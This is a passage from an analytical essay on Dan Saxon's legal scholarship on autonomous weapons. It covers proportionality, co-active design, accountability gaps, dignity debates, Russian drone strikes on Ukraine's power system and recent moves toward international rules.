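- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Could another weapon or method reduce the damage and still do the job?
- If not, how many civilians are likely to be killed or injured?
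- Would that harm be excessive compared with the military advantage?

Software could do much of the work on the first four. It might identify the store, model the blast from several bombs and estimate that the best option would probably kill four civilians. It could not calculate whether those deaths would be excessive. They might be lawful if the store supplied guns that were shelling a town, but unlawful if the enemy was about to abandon the store. The law judges the commander by what he could reasonably expect at the time, not by how many people die.

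Experts disagree about how much incidental civilian loss the law allows. The Red Cross commentary says that such losses should never be extensive. Another group of experts thought they could be, if the expected military advantage was great enough. In 2000 the ICTY prosecutor's office, where Saxon then worked, said that weighing civilian losses against military advantage often means comparing "unlike quantities and values".

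Saxon would let the machine gather and process the information, but the commander would make the final decision and be responsible for choosing precautions. Boothby thought a planner could sometimes settle these questions before launch, for all foreseeable circumstances. Saxon accepted that this might work in a nearly empty area but thought war too unpredictable for it to work everywhere. If a bus full of people stopped beside the ammunition store after launch, a co-active weapon could hold its fire and refer the decision to the commander, who might wait until the bus had gone.

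This works for an ammunition store because it will still be there in ten minutes. If a swarm of drones were attacking from the same village, the commander might have less than a second to decide. He would have to approve the response in advance or risk losing his own troops. Saxon wrote that threats might one day move so fast that deliberate assessment would be "impossible and/or suicidal". In his conclusion, he admitted that the benefits of co-active design shrink as weapons get faster.

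Saxon's fourth proposition has a serious weakness, because it requires states to slow their weapons down while their enemies have a strong incentive to speed theirs up. He argued that the law should shape technology rather than follow it, but he did not explain why a state that expected to lose a battle would accept the slower weapon.

His emphasis on design is still valuable. In 1988 the crew of a US warship in the Strait of Hormuz shot down an Iranian airliner. Saxon noted that the defence system had worked as intended, but its display did not show the crew whether the plane was climbing or descending. This contributed to their mistaken belief that it was a military aircraft, and so to their decision to fire.

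### Why prosecution is not enough

In the thesis chapter on international criminal law, Saxon called exclusive reliance on prosecution "a poor strategy", mainly because criminal law generally deals with past acts and a trial comes only after people have suffered. He credited the point to Louise Arbour, the ICTY's chief prosecutor when he joined.

He expected some prosecutions to be fairly simple. A commander is responsible for the civilians killed if he sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded city, or orders somebody else to, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war there. Saxon cited the appeal judgment in his own Ljuboten case for the definition of ordering, which covers a person in authority who gives an order while aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will result. He used the trial judgment to argue that soldiers keep their legal duties even when they are "torn between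 different views of right and wrong".

He also followed the later ICTY judges who had rejected the specific direction requirement under which Perišić was acquitted, though he qualified this with "for now". Under their rule, someone who supplied autonomous weapons to an army, knowing that this helped it commit crimes, could be guilty of aiding and abetting.

In superior responsibility cases, judges had held that the further a superior was from the crimes, the more evidence they needed that he knew of them. Saxon thought distance would matter less once headquarters could watch attacks live and computers recorded commanders' decisions. Prosecutors might then have a general's own log as evidence, rather than the television reports they had in the Perišić case.

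Most autonomous weapons, unlike soldiers, can have an off switch. Saxon wanted designs to include one and commanders to face prosecution if they failed to use it. He noted that some cyber weapons might have no off switch once released. In 2016 he also published an article on prosecuting violations of the laws of war in cyberwarfare.

He did not use Boškoski's acquittal here, though it raises a problem for his plan. The minister was cleared on the strength of police reports he had not ordered. If a weapon automatically sent its records to military prosecutors, a commander might argue that this fulfilled his duty to punish. Better records would then help prove the crime but also protect a superior who did nothing about it.

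The hardest cases arise when everyone behaves reasonably and the weapon still attacks civilians. Human Rights Watch had warned in 2015 that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, proposed holding the officer in charge of procurement criminally responsible. Saxon agreed only if that officer had knowingly or recklessly approved a flawed weapon. He called a limited accountability gap "the price society pays to avoid a substantial 'dignity gap'" because, he argued, convicting someone without a guilty state of mind would be unfair and would violate that person's own dignity.

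Saxon pointed out that wars fought by people have similar gaps. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on a stolen fuel tanker that allegedly killed more than a hundred civilians. German prosecutors declined to charge him because he had not known that civilians were there. The comparison supports Saxon's view that the gap would not be new, but not his belief that it would stay small, since he also expected greater speed to make guilty intent harder to prove.

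He turned to state responsibility to make up for what criminal trials could not do. A state can be held responsible without proof of any individual's guilt, as the Urrutia case had shown, and Saxon cited that case in a footnote. States would have to exercise due diligence, taking the precautions expected of a well-run government when they design, buy and use weapons. For harm that is hard to blame on anyone, he borrowed three principles from environmental law: preventing foreseeable damage, taking precautions when the risk is uncertain, and making the polluter pay. He would apply them to arms manufacturers as well as states.

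Saxon called this approach more proactive than criminal trials, but the cases he relied on also dealt with harm already done. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay Iran nearly $132 million for the airliner it had shot down eight years earlier. Legal reviews of new weapons offer a better chance of preventing harm. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to carry out these reviews, and Saxon wanted reviewers to insist on co-active designs from the start. But he noted that by 2006 only nine states had told the Red Cross that they had a review procedure.

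## The Kosovo prosecutor's office, Fighting Machines and later work, 2017 to 2026

Saxon returned to prosecution in 2017, the year after his doctorate, as senior legal adviser at the Specialist Prosecutor's Office in The Hague, which brings cases before the Kosovo Specialist Chambers. Kosovo's parliament set up this court in 2015, after a Council of Europe report accused members of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) of abusing and killing prisoners. The court is part of Kosovo's legal system and covers crimes from 1998 to 2000, but its judges and prosecutors come from other countries. It sits abroad mainly because witnesses against former KLA commanders had reason to fear for their safety in Kosovo.

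The office's best-known defendant is Hashim Thaçi, a wartime KLA leader who resigned as president of Kosovo in November 2020 after a judge confirmed the indictment against him. His trial opened in April 2023, after Saxon had left the office. Saxon's Leiden University profile gives his title and dates there but lists no cases, so it doesn't show whether he worked on Thaçi's.

He returned to Leiden University College in 2022 and is now a senior lecturer there. He has taught a course on impunity and trained judges, prosecutors and investigators from countries including Colombia, Guatemala and Libya. He also has author pages at Just Security, an online law and policy journal, and at OpenGlobalRights, a human rights website.

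### From thesis to book

The University of Pennsylvania Press published *Fighting Machines* on 3 December 2021, while Saxon was still at the prosecutor's office. He called it a "predictive legal history", according to *Tracy Picks a Franklin's Fave*, a post by Tracy Kellmer, the press's marketing operations manager. Saxon wanted to anticipate how armies and police might use autonomous weapons without breaking international law. Some of his examples already existed, including a swarm of thirteen US Navy boats running software first written for a Mars rover.

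In the book, Saxon keeps the thesis's main argument and its remedy, co-active design, but narrows his central claim. In the thesis, he objected to handing machines "complex, value-based decisions". On the first page of the book, he objects to delegating "moral judgement" to lethal weapons. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because almost anything a staff officer does could be a complex, value-based decision, including dividing up scarce fuel.

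Chapter 7 of the book deals with states and arms manufacturers. In his thesis, Saxon had already proposed holding both to principles from environmental law. Under a polluter-pays rule, for example, a company that sold a weapon with faulty target-recognition software might have to compensate the people the weapon injured, even if no prosecutor could show that anybody meant to harm them. That would fill part of the accountability gap without convicting anyone who lacked a guilty mind. But international law mostly binds states, so national parliaments would have to impose the duty on companies, and countries that export advanced weapons would have little reason to go first.

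### Whose dignity?

The publisher's description of *Fighting Machines* makes it look as if Saxon had changed his mind. According to the University of Pennsylvania Press, he argues in the book that using autonomous weapons to take human life violates human dignity. In his thesis, he had written that otherwise lawful killing by an autonomous weapon does not violate the dignity of the person killed.

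The description almost certainly compresses his argument. A few lines later, the publisher says the violation is suffered by the soldiers, commanders and police officers who used to make such decisions. Anna-Katharina Ferl, then a doctoral researcher at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, read the book the same way in her 2022 review for *Ethics & International Affairs*, which quotes it page by page.

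Supporters of autonomous weapons say that more accurate machines will save lives. Saxon replies on page 39 that "we must choose between different dignities", a phrase that fits the thesis less well. Ferl explains that Saxon was weighing the lives such machines might save now against the moral agency that people would lose over time. But in the thesis, Saxon had answered Peter Asaro by separating the loss of life from the loss of dignity. If saving a life protects one of the "dignities", the victim's dignity is at stake after all.

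The thesis contains a precedent for this kind of choice. During the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln refused to return freed slaves in exchange for Union prisoners, and thousands of those prisoners went on suffering in Southern camps. Both groups faced captivity. In Saxon's case, some people face death while others would gradually lose practice in making moral decisions, and it is much less obvious that the second group should take priority.

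### Reviews and objections

David Luban of Georgetown called Saxon's book the best he knew on the subject, and Sarah Knuckey of Columbia called it essential reading. The publisher used both comments to promote the book, so Ferl's review is better evidence of its reception. She praised Saxon for going beyond humanitarian law, especially in showing that states will need new domestic laws before their police use such weapons. She was less convinced by his choice between dignities.

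Ferl thought that the dignity of the people who use force could not be separated from the dignity of their targets. If biased data lead software to pick out the wrong people, an officer who blindly follows the software both wrongs them and gives up his own judgment. Saxon can accept this, because he denies only that an otherwise lawful killing by a machine violates the victim's dignity, and an attack based on data that the officer should have questioned may well be unlawful.

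Her other objection was that soldiers often fail to show the moral judgment Saxon credits them with. He had drawn on Karl Marlantes, a Vietnam veteran who wrote about the morality of killing, and Ferl asked about the soldiers who committed atrocities in the same war. In his thesis, Saxon had described the crimes of Nazi officials and Islamic State fighters to show that many people never grow morally, and he quoted a former president of the Red Cross who thought a robot might behave more ethically in battle than a human being. The thesis suggests he could answer Ferl that a soldier who murders has misused his judgment but still has it, which is why a court may punish him. But if human judgment goes wrong so often, protecting it may not protect civilians, and Saxon has to defend it for its own sake.

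Leonard Kahn, a philosopher at Loyola University New Orleans, argued in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) that dignity can be a reason to use the weapons. He imagined an officer in a just war who must capture a strategic position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has advanced machines that can reliably tell civilians from fighters. Kahn concluded that dignity permits the officer to send the machines, and requires it if taking the position would also prevent mass abuses. He also argued that, other things being equal, the officer should prefer the machines even to disciplined soldiers if the machines are better at sparing civilians.

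Kahn was arguing against a complete ban, which Saxon doesn't want either. A co-active weapon could also mostly handle distinguishing civilians from fighters while an officer approved the attack, so in many cases nobody would have to choose between human judgment and fewer civilian deaths. The example becomes a problem for Saxon when the machine must act faster than the officer can think. He would then have to accept civilian deaths that a faster weapon could have avoided.

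Kahn held that violations of "basic" dignity, those that damage people's ability to direct their own lives within the bounds of morality, matter more than lesser violations. Saxon could claim that an officer who loses the ability to judge suffers such a violation. But nobody loses that ability in a single attack, so his reply depends on his prediction that commanders will lose it over many years. His thesis had offered only indirect evidence for that prediction.

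In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) proposes a mechanism for that loss, arguing that soldiers acquire military virtues by repetition on the job and will gradually lose them if machines take over the work. This is plausible, and armies could test it by comparing the decisions of officers who have spent years with such weapons with those of officers who have not.

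Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, sees strong reasons for a ban but advised campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, pointed out that other weapons offend dignity too. (The "Saxton" she discusses is a different writer.) This does little to weaken Saxon's version of the argument, because he objects to people handing over their judgment and can agree that they do so elsewhere. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, discuss Lavender and Gospel, systems used in the Gaza conflict to support human decisions. If an officer approves such a system's recommendations without thinking, Saxon's argument applies even though a person gives the order.

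Sharkey's complaint that "dignity" has several meanings is more serious. She distinguishes the dignity that everyone has and nobody can take away from kinds that people have in varying degrees, for example through honourable conduct. Human rights declarations rest on the dignity that everyone has. Saxon describes something that officers can lose through disuse, which looks more like the kinds that vary, so he can't simply rely on the declarations for legal authority. He could answer that a torturer violates his victim's dignity even though he can't take it away. But then he would have to show that an army mistreats an officer merely by relieving him of a decision, which is hard to believe.

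Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher whose work Sharkey summarises, would limit dignity to a few basic rights of individuals, including a minimum of freedom to act and decide. An officer who hands over one class of decisions still has far more freedom than that. Of all these objections, Birnbacher's weakens Saxon's position the most, because it applies directly to the people whose dignity Saxon wants to protect.

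*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges critics who condemn autonomous weapons because machines aren't human. This challenge applies only partly to Saxon. He thinks machines will never make moral judgments, but his worry about their operators would remain even if the machines obeyed the law perfectly.

### Drones and Ukraine's power stations

In his chapter for *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Saxon applied the law to Russia's war in Ukraine, which was still going on. Between 10 October 2022 and 1 February 2023, Russia launched at least 13 waves of missiles and drones at Ukraine's power system, affecting 20 of the country's 24 regions. By December it had damaged every thermal and hydroelectric plant. Millions of people went without electricity or heat at times that winter.

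Saxon concentrated on the Shahed, an Iranian-made drone that dives into its target with 30 to 50 kilograms of explosives. Russia often launched them in groups of five to a dozen or more. Operators program the target before launch. If satellite guidance fails, the software estimates the drone's position from motion sensors and ignores any sensor that stops working. Saxon treated this as military AI under a broad US definition, but Russian planners, not the drones, chose the power stations as targets. He also mentioned the KUB-BLA and Lancet drones, which use cameras and algorithms to identify military objects, but did not analyse attacks with them.

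An army may attack a power station that supplies enemy forces, even if civilians also depend on it, but it must take feasible precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. Saxon thought Russia had probably done neither. The first week of strikes damaged 30 per cent of Ukraine's power plants, so commanders could foresee what more strikes would do in winter. Russia's UN ambassador had defended the campaign by referring to "precision weapons". Saxon argued that this weakened Russia's case, because an army with accurate weapons could have concentrated on installations that served the Ukrainian military.

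He added that the strikes had little effect on Ukrainian operations. The legal test is what commanders expected to gain, so the lack of effect proves little about the first attacks, though it counts for more after months of poor results. His finding on terror is less secure, because he stated the rule that terrorising civilians must be the primary purpose of an attack but concluded only that it was "an important purpose" of these strikes.

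Saxon argued that no army uses expensive drones for months without orders from above, and that a court with evidence of particular orders could convict commanders and even President Vladimir Putin. At the ICC, planners, programmers and drone operators might also be liable for essential contributions to a common criminal plan.

He thought superior responsibility would work too. The coordination of the attacks was evidence of effective control, and commanders must have known about the blackouts because the whole world did. He had reasoned similarly about Perišić and the television reports from Sarajevo. Days or weeks passed between the waves, which gave superiors time to suspend the attacks, report them or resign. But if the superiors ordered the attacks, as Saxon believed, prosecutors would have little need for this theory.

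In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over strikes on Ukraine's power system, including Sergei Shoigu, a former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The court said those two men could be liable for ordering the strikes or for failing to control their subordinates.

Russia is responsible as a state for what its armed forces do, but Iran's responsibility is harder to establish. A state that helps another break international law is responsible if it knows the circumstances, gives the help to facilitate the wrongful act, and would have broken the law by doing the same thing itself. Iran sent an initial 46 drones in August 2022 and dozens of trainers in October. By late December, Ukraine reported that Iran had supplied 1,700 Shaheds.

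Saxon inferred Iran's purpose from its continued supply of drones while Russia was openly using them against the power system. The judges who acquitted General Perišić had refused to draw a similar inference from his continued supply of the Bosnian Serb army. Iran could also argue that it was helping an ally fight a war, and Saxon did not address that argument.

He concluded that Russian forces had most likely committed war crimes, that courts could hold individuals responsible, and that both states had breached their obligations. He did not use the dignity argument. Responsibility was fairly easy to assign in this case because people had chosen the targets. Saxon warned that faster and more complex weapons could "blur the causal links" between human decisions and crimes.

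### Autonomous killings and the Geneva decision

Harder cases have since come to light. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, probably the first killings by fully autonomous drones. In July 2026 a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without any link to the operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

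If the tanks had no military use, the operators deliberately attacked a civilian object, and their use of the software does not excuse them. If the tanks were a lawful target, the case depends on what the operators knew. Saxon wrote in 2024 that many countries would treat using an AI weapon without properly understanding it as an indiscriminate attack. But he noted that recklessness is not enough for a conviction at the ICC, so an operator who merely took a risk with experimental software might be acquitted.

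*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, similarly argues that accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes when nobody had the required intent or knowledge. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close the gap by adapting command responsibility and the rules on accessories to crimes. They prefer this to strict liability, which requires no guilty mind and which Saxon had also rejected for individuals.

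The two incidents fit Saxon's account of speed less well, because nothing in the descriptions suggests that the drones were too fast for people to follow. Castellanos-Jankiewicz emphasizes electronic jamming more, which cuts the link to the pilot and leaves only the decisions people made before launch. Jamming is also a problem for co-active design, since a drone cannot refer a decision to a commander it cannot reach. Saxon could require the drone to hold its fire in that case, but armies value autonomy partly because it lets drones keep operating despite jamming.

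Governments have slowly begun to act. On 4 September 2026 a UN group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Its definition covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari warned that the word "capable" might include parts of a sensor network that only have the potential to contribute to an attack. The definition does not mention speed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complained that the experts had assigned no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. Saxon had wanted those companies to bear some responsibility.

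On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, *The Science Diplomat* reported. They gave experts two years to draft a text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. On 3 December the Red Cross's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people. Saxon argues for limiting such weapons on different grounds and rejects the view that a machine's decision in itself violates the dignity of the person it kills.
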